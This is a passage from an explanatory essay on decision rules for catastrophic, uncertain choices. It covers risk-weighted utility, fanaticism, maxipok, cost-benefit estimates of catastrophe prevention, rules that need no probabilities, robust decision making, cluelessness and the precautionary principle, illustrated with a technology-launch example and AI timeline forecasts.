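The Allais preferences violate the sure-thing principle. A and B have the same result in the 89% case, as do C and D, so only the other columns should matter. In those columns, A matches C and B matches D. Someone with these preferences seems open to exploitation. Suppose she owns B and pays a small fee to exchange it for A. She then learns that the 89% case has not occurred, so A now gives her OK for certain, while B would give her a 10-in-11 chance of Good. With the numbers above she prefers the gamble, so she pays a second fee to get B back and has lost both fees. If the 89% case does occur, she gets OK, as she would have with B, but has lost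 the first fee.

Buchak replies that only a naive chooser, who takes each step without looking ahead, falls into this trap. A resolute chooser sticks to the plan she made at the start. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and takes this into account. Briggs notes that a sophisticated chooser may pay to avoid learning something before she decides, since the information would lead her to a choice that she now dislikes. Buchak accepts this and argues that the better sequence, in which the chooser learns the news and keeps A anyway, is not really available to her. This reply is coherent but uncomfortable for critical choices, because a government following the rule in this way could have reason to turn down free evidence about a technology before launching it. An expected-utility maximiser never has such a reason.

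The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that the rule produces poor estimates. Suppose one bet pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays 100 if it lands tails. An expected-utility maximiser values each bet at 50, while a cautious person who squares probabilities values each at 25. Whichever way the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the maximiser and 6,250 for the cautious person. Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that this shows one set of estimates is inferior, but not that the cautious person will choose an act that is worse than another in every state. Her reply seems right, because a person can value an option below its average return without being wrong about that average.

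Another objection to Buchak's rule appeals to the long run. In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) argues that a rational person judges whole courses of action, so a cautious person who faces thousands of small gambles should almost always choose the option with the higher expected value. Over a lifetime, Buchak's rule would then give almost the same advice as the theory it was meant to replace. But in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson identifies exceptions, including decisions with especially high stakes and decisions near the end of a person's life. The objection is therefore weakest for critical choices, which have exceptionally high stakes and are where the disagreement matters most.

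Buchak's main example is also disputed. Winning a prize is never a final outcome, because the rest of the winner's life is still uncertain. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) shows that, on one natural way of including that uncertainty, the rule recommends seeking risk in the Allais case. Buchak offered two replies, and *No escape from Allais* (Thoma and Weisberg 2019) found technical and philosophical problems with both. A government should therefore be careful about what it includes in the table. A launch may be the only risk listed there but one of several that the country faces, and adding the others can change what a risk-weighted rule recommends.

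### Does caution favour survival?

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) shows that whether more caution strengthens the case for preventing human extinction depends on what people think survival might bring. Pettigrew's model has four possible futures. Humanity has a 1 in 100 chance of dying out within a century, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a billion years of great happiness, and a 1 in 10 million chance of a billion years of misery. Otherwise the future is middling. The misery is exactly as bad as the happiness is good.

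In this model, reducing the risk of extinction raises the probabilities of the happy and miserable futures in proportion. Happiness is 100 times as likely as misery, so survival has a far higher expected value than extinction. When the probabilities are squared, the happy future's weight falls to 1 in 10 billion, while the miserable future's weight roughly doubles to 2 in 10 million because it is the worst outcome. Misery then counts 2,000 times as much as happiness, so the rule ranks a higher chance of extinction above a lower one. Pettigrew calls the result alarming and stays agnostic about what to conclude. He expects many readers to treat it as a refutation of one of the premises, such as the idea that the value of a future is its total happiness minus its total suffering.

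Pettigrew extends the argument to people who are not cautious themselves. In one example, eight climbers are roped together on a dangerous slope, and the leader cannot consult the others. Five would want to continue and three would want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because a person who exposes others to harm should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Under Buchak's stricter principle, someone choosing for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should assume that person has the most cautious attitude that is reasonable.

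Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reject each step. They suggest the leader should turn back simply because people should not impose serious risks on others without their consent. They also argue that future people's attitudes to risk cannot guide a choice that determines which people will exist. If a couple's first possible child would be timid and their second bold, the decision to have either child might be wrong by that child's own attitude to risk. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* raises the related difficulty that no known principle for combining people's attitudes works when the population varies.

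Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's most practical objection is that someone who fears a miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, and so make better futures more likely. Trying to bring about extinction would involve war or other disasters, which could lead to lasting misery. This is a convincing reason to reject the practical conclusion, but it does not refute Pettigrew's more general point that a cautious rule protects against whichever outcome ranks worst, which in some models is not extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also make an exception for elected representatives, who may have reason to consider the risk attitudes of the people they represent.

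### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Expected value can let a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweigh everything else. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Suppose an enthusiast claims, in the launch example, that launching now has a one-in-a-billion chance of a result worth a trillion points. This raises the score for launching from 90 to about 1,090, and the risk of catastrophe no longer affects the choice. An opponent could invent an equally unlikely benefit of waiting, and nobody could check either claim. Squaring the probabilities reduces the effect, but a large enough payoff restores it. Squaring also roughly doubles the weight on the worst outcome, so a tiny chance of a vast disaster counts for even more than it does under expected value.

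One remedy is to put an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes a future in which a hundred billion people at any time are wonderfully happy and free. Few people would give up a guarantee of this for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. An upper limit explains this preference, but MacAskill and Assadi point out that it also makes the value of an act today depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens fared, since that determines how close the universe already is to the limit.

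Limiting how good a future can be also creates a problem unless there is a limit on how bad it can be, and it is hard to believe that a vast amount of suffering cannot get worse. If only goodness is limited, MacAskill and Assadi calculate, the worst use of all the star systems within reach could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a minuscule chance of that would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. This is fanaticism again, except that the tiny chance is of a terrible outcome instead of a wonderful one.

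Another remedy is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. But the chance of dying on a single short car journey is usually lower than that, and wearing a seat belt is still sensible. The rule's verdict would also depend on whether a driver considered one journey or a lifetime of them.

The best argument for accepting fanaticism is that every alternative has consequences that are very hard to accept. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas consider a series of trades. The first exchanges a guaranteed good outcome for a 99% chance of one ten times as good. Each later trade reduces the probability by a hundredth of its value and makes the outcome ten times better again. Every trade looks like an improvement, but after 1,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about 0.004%. Someone who rejects that final gamble must either say that at some point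 no prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower chance, or give up transitivity, the principle that a series of improvements must end in something better than the starting point.

Nobody has found a solution without drawbacks, but the puzzle does not affect every critical choice. A 10% risk of catastrophe is large enough to take seriously without assuming astronomical stakes. The puzzle matters most when someone multiplies a very small change in probability by the value of millions of years of civilisation, as Tarsney's models sometimes do.

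### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a simpler rule for people who want to do the most good impartially. Maxipok, short for "maximise the probability of an OK outcome", counts an outcome as OK if it avoids existential catastrophe. In the launch example, the result depends on what counts as an existential catastrophe. If only a score of 0 does, launching has a 90% chance of an OK outcome, while waiting and never launching both have 100%, so maxipok ranks those two equally even though waiting is worth 87 and never launching is worth 40. If losing the technology for good also counts, the chances are 90% for launching, 95% for waiting and zero for never launching. Maxipok doesn't recommend launching under either definition, although launching has the highest expected value.

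As a guide to the long-term future, maxipok works best if nearly all possible futures are either close to the best or close to worthless, and if nobody can move the world to anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. They split the effect of an action into two parts:

change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The action is marked x, and the baseline of doing nothing is marked b. The first part comes from a change in the risk of catastrophe. The second part, which Maxipok in effect leaves out, comes from a change in how well the future goes if there is no catastrophe.

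Their main example is a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero but lock in authoritarian controls that make the future 5% worse forever. If the future is otherwise worth 100, the lower risk adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the controls subtract 5. Following maxipok would mean choosing the world government, even though this reduces expected value from 99 to 95.

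MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for Dichotomy. The first is that any civilisation that is good enough will eventually reach the best form of society. They reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid hearing the arguments. The second is that goodness has a low upper limit, so most surviving civilisations would come close to it, but this leads to the problems described above. The third is that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than almost any other likely use, so only a civilisation devoted to it would count for much. They are agnostic about this argument, and add that even if it is right, different groups may control different parts of space. If a third of the resources went to the best use, the future would have about a third of its possible value.

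They also argue that someone who is unsure whether Dichotomy is true should average over both possibilities, and that this average usually includes plenty of middling futures. The average could still be dichotomous if the stakes were far higher in the cases where Dichotomy holds, but they argue that this reasoning invites fanaticism.

MacAskill's related essays use rough estimates to make the same case. Forethought's *Better Futures* puts the chance of surviving this century above 80%, but estimates that a surviving civilisation would achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future. If we take 80% and 10% as round figures, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best feasible. Eliminating all risk to survival would raise it to 10%, while leaving that risk unchanged but making the future as good as possible if we survive would raise it to 80%. The 10% figure depends on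 the view that even a rich civilisation could easily miss the narrow range of futures close to the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) defend this view in *No Easy Eutopia*. The comparison shows how much room there is for improvement, but not how much a given effort would achieve.

In replies to *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers defended the rule on more modest grounds. One noted that Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb, which people should compare with other rules of thumb rather than dismiss over one counterexample. The same reader suggested that a weaker form of Dichotomy might be enough, because most kinds of lock-in that lead away from the best futures may leave less than 10% of those futures' value and so be existential catastrophes anyway. Another pointed out that China, Russia and the United States might agree not to end the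 world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in. This last point is a strong argument for using maxipok in diplomacy, but MacAskill and Assadi's example is a good reason not to use it alone when a measure against extinction would also concentrate power permanently.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Much of this debate is about how to value an enormous future. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments have good reason to spend far more on preventing catastrophe even if they give no weight to future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to derive a risk of about 17% over the next century, or 1.85% over a decade if the risk is constant. On these figures,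 the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then cost a set of measures that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in a few steps:

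1. A person's chance of dying in a global catastrophe, if one occurs, is at least 5 in 9, because the world has fewer than 9 billion people.
2. Across 330 million Americans, a cut of 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 lives on average.
3. The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of a statistical life, which it bases on what people pay to avoid small risks of death, is $7 million. This makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.
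4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The measures pass the test comfortably, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. With less cautious assumptions, including a cut of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to one based on the far future because voters would not accept the policies that the latter implies. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. They argue that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on the far future. Governments could also fund projects that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild,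 to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them.

The most doubtful number is the 0.1 percentage point reduction. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining a huge number of worlds like this one and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This claim is a judgement, but the argument has some margin for error because, under their cautious assumptions, the measures break even at a reduction of about 0.06 points.

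The method is also better suited to prevention budgets than to a choice like the launch. It prices small changes in risk, and the measures would lower each American's chance of death by about 1 in 1,800. At $7 million for a statistical life, avoiding a 10% risk of death would be worth $700,000 to each person. Most people couldn't pay that much, and a 10% risk is far larger than the risks from which officials derived the price.

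## Which rules work when no probabilities can be given?

Shulman and Thornley used Toby Ord's estimates of how likely catastrophes are to calculate the monetary value of preventing them. Someone who rejects those estimates and has no others cannot do the same calculation. Several rules, most from around 1950, require only the outcomes in a decision table. They give different answers in the launch example, and each can lead to choices that are hard to defend.

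### Rules that use only the outcomes

The mathematician Abraham Wald proposed maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcomes, adapting it from game theory. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* describes the decision-maker as playing safe by treating nature as a hostile opponent. In the launch example, the worst outcomes are 0 for launching, 35 for waiting and 40 for never launching, so the best choice under maximin is never to launch. Compared with waiting, never launching gives up 50 points if the technology is safe now and 45 if it needs more work, and gains only 5 if it can never be safe. Assuming the worst makes sense against an opponent who wants to win, but deciding to launch a technology does not make it dangerous. Many defenders of maximin therefore limit it to decisions that meet special conditions.

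Leonard Savage's rule, minimax regret, defines regret as the difference between an option's payoff in a given state and the best payoff available in that state. The decision-maker finds the largest regret for each option and chooses the option for which it is smallest. Launching has a regret of 85 if the technology needs more work, and never launching has a regret of 60 if the technology was safe all along. Waiting has a regret of at most 10, so the rule recommends waiting. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) suggest the rule for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards.

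An older rule, associated with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives every state the same probability when there is no reason to think any one more likely than another. Under this rule, launching has an expected value of 33.3, waiting 70 and never launching 40.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who later shared a Nobel prize for other work, wanted something between pessimism and optimism. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces his rule to a series of short notes from 1951. It combines the best and worst outcomes of each option:

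score = α × best outcome + (1 − α) × worst outcome

The number α measures the decision-maker's optimism, from 0 to 1. In the launch example, never launching scores 40, waiting scores 90α + 35(1 − α) = 35 + 55α, and launching scores 100α. Waiting scores highest when α is between 1/11 (about 0.09) and 7/9 (about 0.78). The rule therefore favours waiting for a wide range of attitudes, but it favours never launching if α is below this range and launching if α is above it.

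| Option | Worst outcome | Largest regret | Average | Hurwicz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0 | 85 | 33.3 | 100α |
| Wait | 35 | 10 | 70 | 35 + 55α |
| Never launch | 40 | 60 | 40 | 40 |

### The defects of each rule

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied rules of this kind by asking which conditions each of them satisfies. Four of the conditions cause most of the trouble:

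- Adding a new option should not change how the old options rank against each other. Minimax regret breaks this condition.
- Listing the same state twice should not change the ranking. The equal-probability rule breaks this one.
- Adding the same bonus to every option in one state should not change the ranking. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule both break this.
- If two options are equally good, tossing a coin to choose between them should be no worse than taking either. Hurwicz's rule breaks this too, unless α is zero.

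Milnor showed that no rule can satisfy every condition on his list, although each looks reasonable by itself. A rule that satisfies the conditions about new options and bonuses, along with a few basic ones, must treat all states as equally likely, so listing a state twice doubles its weight.

In the launch example, suppose an adviser proposes a fourth option of abandoning the technology and spending everything on a rival that works only if the original can never be safe. This option scores 10 if the original is safe now or needs more work, and 98 if it can never be safe. The largest regret for waiting is then 98 − 35 = 63, in the last state. The largest regret for never launching is still 60, and the new option's is 90. Adding an option that the decision-maker does not take therefore switches the minimax regret choice from waiting to never launching. A defender could say that regret is about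 missed opportunities, so a new opportunity should count. That is a fair reply for a private person, but in a political decision, counting new opportunities would let advisers influence the result by adding proposals that nobody intends to adopt.

The equal-probability rule depends on how someone divides the states. If an enthusiast lists 13 ways the technology could be safe now, and leaves the other two states undivided, launching has the highest average. Other rules have a similar problem. An analyst might merge the two unsafe states into one and score waiting at 60 there, halfway between 85 and 35. The worst outcome for waiting would then be 60, and maximin would recommend waiting.

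A bonus unrelated to the choice can also change what maximin recommends. If an unrelated policy made everyone 10 points better off in the state where the technology can never be safe, the worst outcome for waiting would rise to 45. The worst outcome for never launching would stay at 40, because that option still yields 40 in the other two states, so maximin would again switch to waiting. Hurwicz's rule uses only the best and worst outcomes of each option. An option that ends in catastrophe in one state out of a hundred and yields 100 points in the rest therefore gets the same score as one that yields 100 points in a single state and ends in catastrophe in the other 99.

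The condition about new options seems the hardest to give up in a critical choice, since people usually keep thinking of new options until the decision is made. But the more practical weakness of all these rules is that they cannot use partial knowledge. Advisers who cannot agree on a probability may still agree that the technology is more likely to be safe than not.

### Using a set of probabilities

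In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg returned to Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, which many economists had doubted affected behaviour. His best-known example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they prefer the bet whose odds they know. No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first implies that the probability of black is below one third and the second implies that it is above one third.

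Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler built a rule around this attitude in 1989, called maxmin expected utility. The decision-maker keeps every probability distribution that seems reasonable, calculates each option's expected utility under each one, and ranks the options by their lowest result. They derived the rule from axioms that weaken independence. Mixing the same guaranteed outcome into each of two options must not change their ranking, but mixing in an uncertain outcome may.

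Suppose everyone in the launch example accepts that the technology has at least a 50% chance of being safe now, but nobody can say more than that. The lowest expected value is 50 for launching, 40 for never launching, and 62.5 for waiting (0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 35, assuming the technology never becomes safe if it is not safe now). The rule therefore recommends waiting. If the agreed minimum were 90%, the lowest values would be 90 for launching and 84.5 for waiting, so the rule would recommend launching. If people could not agree on any minimum, the rule would be the same as maximin.

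In this example, maxmin expected utility has the same switching points as Hurwicz's rule. Waiting beats never launching once the agreed minimum chance that the technology is safe exceeds 1/11, and launching beats waiting once it exceeds 7/9. Maxmin expected utility is easier to argue about because people can look for evidence about that minimum, whereas Hurwicz's α only describes someone's temperament.

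However, the edges of the set may be as arbitrary as a single probability. Excluding one far-fetched theory can change the recommendation. A person who follows the rule may also prefer not to receive new information, because it can widen the set. The same preference can arise under Buchak's theory. A more permissive approach allows any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. With a minimum of 50%, this would allow launching and waiting but rule out never launching. This approach requires less caution but may leave the decision-maker without a single recommendation.

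### Robust decision making

All the rules so far take the options as given. Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed, also helps people to design better ones. It has four steps, which analysts repeat as often as they need to:

1. They propose one or more plans, list the uncertain factors and agree on what would count as failure.
2. They run each plan through a computer model many times, with a different combination of assumptions each time.
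3. They search the results for a short description of the futures in which a plan fails.
4. They revise the plan to deal with that weakness and test it again.

In traditional analysis, people first agree on probabilities and then look for the best plan. Here they consider probability late, and ask only whether the futures in which the plan fails are likely enough to worry about. People who disagree about nearly everything else can sometimes agree on the answer.

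The launch example shows the method on a small scale. Suppose the test used while waiting sometimes misses a danger, in which case the decision-maker launches and gets 0. Nobody knows how often this happens, so the analysts try error rates from 0% to 50% in steps of one percentage point. Combining these 51 rates with the three states of the world gives 153 futures. A plan fails in a future if its average result there is more than 15 points below that of the best plan.

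Launching at once fails in 102 of the futures and never launching in 87. Waiting fails in 22, those where the technology can never be safe and the test misses the danger at least 29% of the time. The analysts therefore propose a second, independent test, which adds further delay and lowers the score by 2 points in every state. This plan fails in only one future, where the error rate is 50%. The method has narrowed a general worry about waiting to a specific question about how good the tests are.

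Nidhi Kalra and colleagues used robust decision making in a 2015 World Bank study of Lima's water supply. The city's water utility had a master plan for long-term investment but could not predict demand or how climate change would affect its rivers. The team tested the plan in many different futures and worked with the utility to find a cheaper set of projects that kept supplies reliable in as many of those futures as possible. They concluded that the utility did not need every project and could save 25% of its investment costs, or more than $600 million. It could also postpone some projects until it knew more about the climate and demand.

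This result is useful, but Lima's planners had advantages that people facing a critical choice usually lack. Engineers understand how reservoirs and pipelines work, and a utility can build its projects one at a time. If a model leaves out an important mechanism, running it thousands of times will not reveal the omission. Counting failures can also mislead. Waiting failed in 22 of 153 futures in the launch example, but this does not mean it has a 14% chance of failing. Including error rates up to 60% would have produced more failures without any new evidence about the test.

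### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before a plan gives an unacceptable result. The decision-maker sets a minimum requirement and chooses the plan that can tolerate the largest error. In symbols, the robustness of option q is

robustness(q) = the largest h such that q meets the requirement in every case within distance h of the estimate

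The earlier estimate was a 90% chance that the technology is safe now, with the rest split equally between the two unsafe states. If p is the true chance that it is safe now, launching has an expected value of 100p and waiting has one of 60 + 30p. With a minimum requirement of 80, launching is acceptable if p is at least 80%, so the estimate can be 10 percentage points too high. Waiting is acceptable if p is at least about 67%, so the estimate can be 23 points too high, which makes waiting the more robust choice. If the requirement is 88 and the estimate is exactly right, only launching is acceptable.

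The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has called info-gap a "voodoo decision theory". He showed that its robustness measure is a form of maximin based only on the worst case near the estimate. If uncertainty is severe, the estimate may be far from the truth, and a plan's performance near the estimate may be a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. With the requirement of 88, for example, info-gap recommends launching because launching still meets the requirement if the estimate is off by 2 points. But if the true chance is 50%, launching has an expected value of 50, compared with 75 for waiting.

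Ben-Haim replies that info-gap is meant to find a result that is good enough, and that a worst case may not exist if the uncertainty has no known limits. This explains why someone might want the method, but it does not answer the objection about poor estimates. Info-gap is best seen as a way to check how much a plan relies on an estimate that people already have some reason to trust. For a technology without precedent, they may have no such estimate.

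### Applying these methods to AI policy

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence are a good example of deep uncertainty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. People in the same organisation who look at the same data often disagree, and nobody can check their record on an event that happens only once.

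Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend using forecasts as defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for an attack on the scale of 9/11 even if they think it unlikely, because it would do so much harm. Similarly, governments should look for measures that are useful whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring technical experts, learning to evaluate AI systems, tracking their capabilities and setting up forums for international coordination. Other policies depend on timing: strict safety requirements in the near term make sense if AGI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes that it is not.

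On security, the study advises governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be much worse than building AI evaluation capacity too early. This is essentially an argument from minimax regret. Sarma and colleagues also describe how such reasoning can go wrong. The harms of excessive caution, including research that nobody pursues and start-ups that cannot afford to comply with regulations, are hard to see or measure. If analysts leave them out, they will underestimate the regret from overpreparing, and almost any precaution will seem justified.

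The study proposes that governments reconsider their plans if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. But it warns against letting such thresholds trigger automatic responses, since AI has passed remarkable milestones before without much change in policy. That history could equally support automatic responses, because officials can easily ignore a threshold that does not commit them to anything.

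The strategy chapter sorts policies by judgement rather than by simulation, so it shares the aims of robust decision making but leaves out the search for conditions in which policies fail. It does identify one important case of failure, which is that many of the recommended preparations will not be ready if AGI arrives within a few years. Some researchers have proposed simulating AI companies, regulators and users to test policies in many futures, but these proposals are still rough outlines. Such a model would also need assumptions about how governments and companies behave, which people disagree about.

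Toby Ord discussed a more personal kind of regret in *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will transform the world within five years, and an 80% chance that it will do so between three and a hundred years from now. Some people avoid projects that take five years to pay off, such as writing a book, because they imagine feeling foolish if AI made the work pointless just before they finished. Ord argues that they should consider expected value instead. A 20% risk that a project becomes pointless is a modest loss if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quicker one.

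Ord's criticism applies more to the fear of feeling foolish than to Savage's minimax regret rule. If the quick project is worth 1 and the slow one is worth 10 unless AI arrives first, the maximum regret is 9 for choosing the quick project and 1 for choosing the slow one, so the rule selects the slow project, as Ord does. The two approaches disagree only when the slow project's advantage is small. If it is worth 1.5 and has an 80% chance of finishing before AI arrives, its expected value is 1.2, which still beats the quick project, but its maximum regret is 1, compared with 0.5 for the quick project. People who worry about wasting five years tend to forget that they could also regret reaching the 2030s without a treaty or safer technology that someone could have started on in 2026.

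Ord also rejects the idea that a government that doesn't know the date can assume whichever one it likes. If some experts expect a volcano to erupt within a year and others expect it to take at least ten, a nearby town should prepare an evacuation plan and also start building defences against the lava. This is sensible advice when the town can afford both, but it helps less with a choice between launching a technology and renouncing it, because nobody can do both.

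### When the decisive outcomes are unknown

Every method described so far needs a list of what might happen. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that people can foresee only a tiny part of the consequences of even an ordinary action. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, and one of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. Almost any action changes who meets whom and when they have children, and so who exists in later centuries. Lenman concluded that this ignorance is a serious problem for theories that judge actions by all their consequences.

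In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of uncertainty about the long-run effects of an action. She called the first simple cluelessness. Helping someone across a road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might not helping. Since there is no reason to think either more likely, the unknown effects cancel out in expectation, and Greaves thought this kind harmless. Complex cluelessness is harder to deal with, because there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, a charity that prevents deaths from malaria may also affect population growth, with consequences for politics and the environment that could be good or bad.

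A set of probabilities can represent complex cluelessness. Suppose that, depending on which reasonable distribution someone uses, a policy is anywhere from 100 points worse than doing nothing to 120 points better. Adding a 5-point benefit changes the range to between −95 and 125, so it is still unclear whether the policy is better than doing nothing. Doing nothing to avoid the worst case is also risky, because it has long-run effects too and could be up to 120 points worse than the original policy.

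Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, describes how a single new idea can reverse a conclusion. He compares this to a hiker who carefully adjusts her route and then finds that the magnet in her compass has come loose. A crucial consideration is an idea or fact that would overturn someone's view of where to direct their efforts. Several of them can pull in alternating directions, as in his example of whether to fund nanotechnology:

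1. It could bring great benefits in medicine and energy, so people should fund it.
2. It could also produce terrible weapons, so they should not.
3. Someone will develop it anyway, and it would be better if responsible people did so first, so they should.
4. Responsible people are already ahead, and more money would leave less time to prepare, so they should not.
5. Nobody will prepare seriously until a large project begins, and one that begins early will take longer, so they should fund it now.
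6. It would be safer to develop superintelligence first, since that could remove the danger from nanotechnology but not the other way round, so they should oppose funding.
7. Opposition would alienate the scientists whose help they need, so they should work with them instead.

We have no reason to think that the seventh step is the last. Bostrom suggests that such reversals are less common when people pursue ordinary goals, because billions of others have already tried to stay healthy or raise a family and have learned what works. Someone who wants to improve the next billion years has no such experience to draw on. However, the steps in his example are not equally strong, and an argument does not deserve the most weight just because it came last. People could check the fifth step by looking at when safety work began on other technologies, whereas the sixth depends on what superintelligence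 would do.

Chess programs have a similar difficulty because they cannot calculate every possible game. Bostrom notes that they look some moves ahead and then score the position using simple signs, such as the number of pieces left. His maxipok rule plays the same role in decisions about the long-term future. But chess players learned which signs to trust by playing many games to the end, and nobody has been able to test maxipok that way.

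Unawareness makes the problem worse, because some considerations have not occurred to anyone. A medieval philanthropist who wanted to help distant generations might have paid to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and would probably not have thought of supporting science. People today may be missing something just as important. If so, adding up the effects they have thought of may not even show whether an action is good or bad overall.

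Greaves and MacAskill offer two replies in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. One is that a rational choice depends on what people know when they make it, and overlooking a possibility is much like lacking any other information. The other is to add a catch-all state to the decision table for everything nobody has thought of, and give it a probability and a value for each option. Critics answer that people have no basis for choosing those values. The history of technology suggests that unforeseen effects are often harmful, but people tend to notice the dangers of acting more readily than those of doing nothing. It is also unclear which past decisions resemble a critical choice closely enough to learn from.

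Many writers prefer to keep options open so that better-informed people can decide later. One advantage is that no one has to name the unknown possibilities now. Critics object that this helps only if those later people use their options well, and that a measure meant to preserve options may have unforeseen effects of its own. Both objections are correct, but they apply more strongly to elaborate interventions than to postponing an irreversible action.

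A catch-all state can also show when unawareness matters most. In the launch example with equal probabilities, waiting is worth 70 and never launching is worth 40. If there is also a 10% chance of something nobody has imagined, and the three known states stay equally likely, never launching would have to be more than 270 points better than waiting in that unknown state to change the ranking. That is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100. On that scale, the unknown state could change the ranking only if its probability exceeded about 23%. A government that mainly cares about the next few decades may be able to limit how much is at stake in this way. Someone who counts the value of millions of years cannot, so a small chance of an unknown outcome could outweigh everything else in the table.

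## When does the threat of catastrophe justify precaution?

A government that cannot say how likely a catastrophe is may still decide to guard against it. Since the 1980s, governments have written this idea, now known as the precautionary principle, into treaties on the ozone layer, biodiversity and the climate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* attributes its appeal partly to past failures. For example, regulators waited for proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time they had it, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

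### Harm, evidence and response

At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists went further at the Wingspread conference in Wisconsin. They declared that people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. They also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

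Both statements combine a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a response. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls this combination a tripod and treats each leg as adjustable. One version would ban any activity that might cause irreversible harm. Another would replace an activity, where feasible, if there is some scientific evidence that it will cause such harm. In the launch example, the first version would stop the launch merely because such harm is possible. The second would stop it only if someone produced evidence of danger and showed that waiting was a feasible substitute.

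Critics say the principle is either trivial or irrational, depending on the version. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, finds the Rio wording sensible, but hardly anyone demands complete certainty before taking a precaution. Most of the debate is therefore about stronger versions, which require precautions that a cost-benefit analysis might not support.

### Gardiner's core version

The political philosopher John Rawls used maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome, in his 1971 theory of justice. He imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, and argued that they would protect the worst-off. Rawls did not think maximin suited most decisions, so he described the special features that made it reasonable for this one. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) used those features to define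 a "core" precautionary principle. In its full form, which he published in 2006, it has four conditions:

1. Nobody knows the probabilities, or the available estimates are very unreliable.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

If all four conditions hold, the decision-makers should follow maximin. Gardiner argued that climate change is a reasonable candidate. Some of its possible outcomes are catastrophic, and nobody knows the probability of abrupt changes. A common estimate put the cost of stabilising emissions at about 2% of world production. The economist Thomas Schelling calculated that with a permanent loss of that size, income per person in the United States would double by 2062 instead of 2060.

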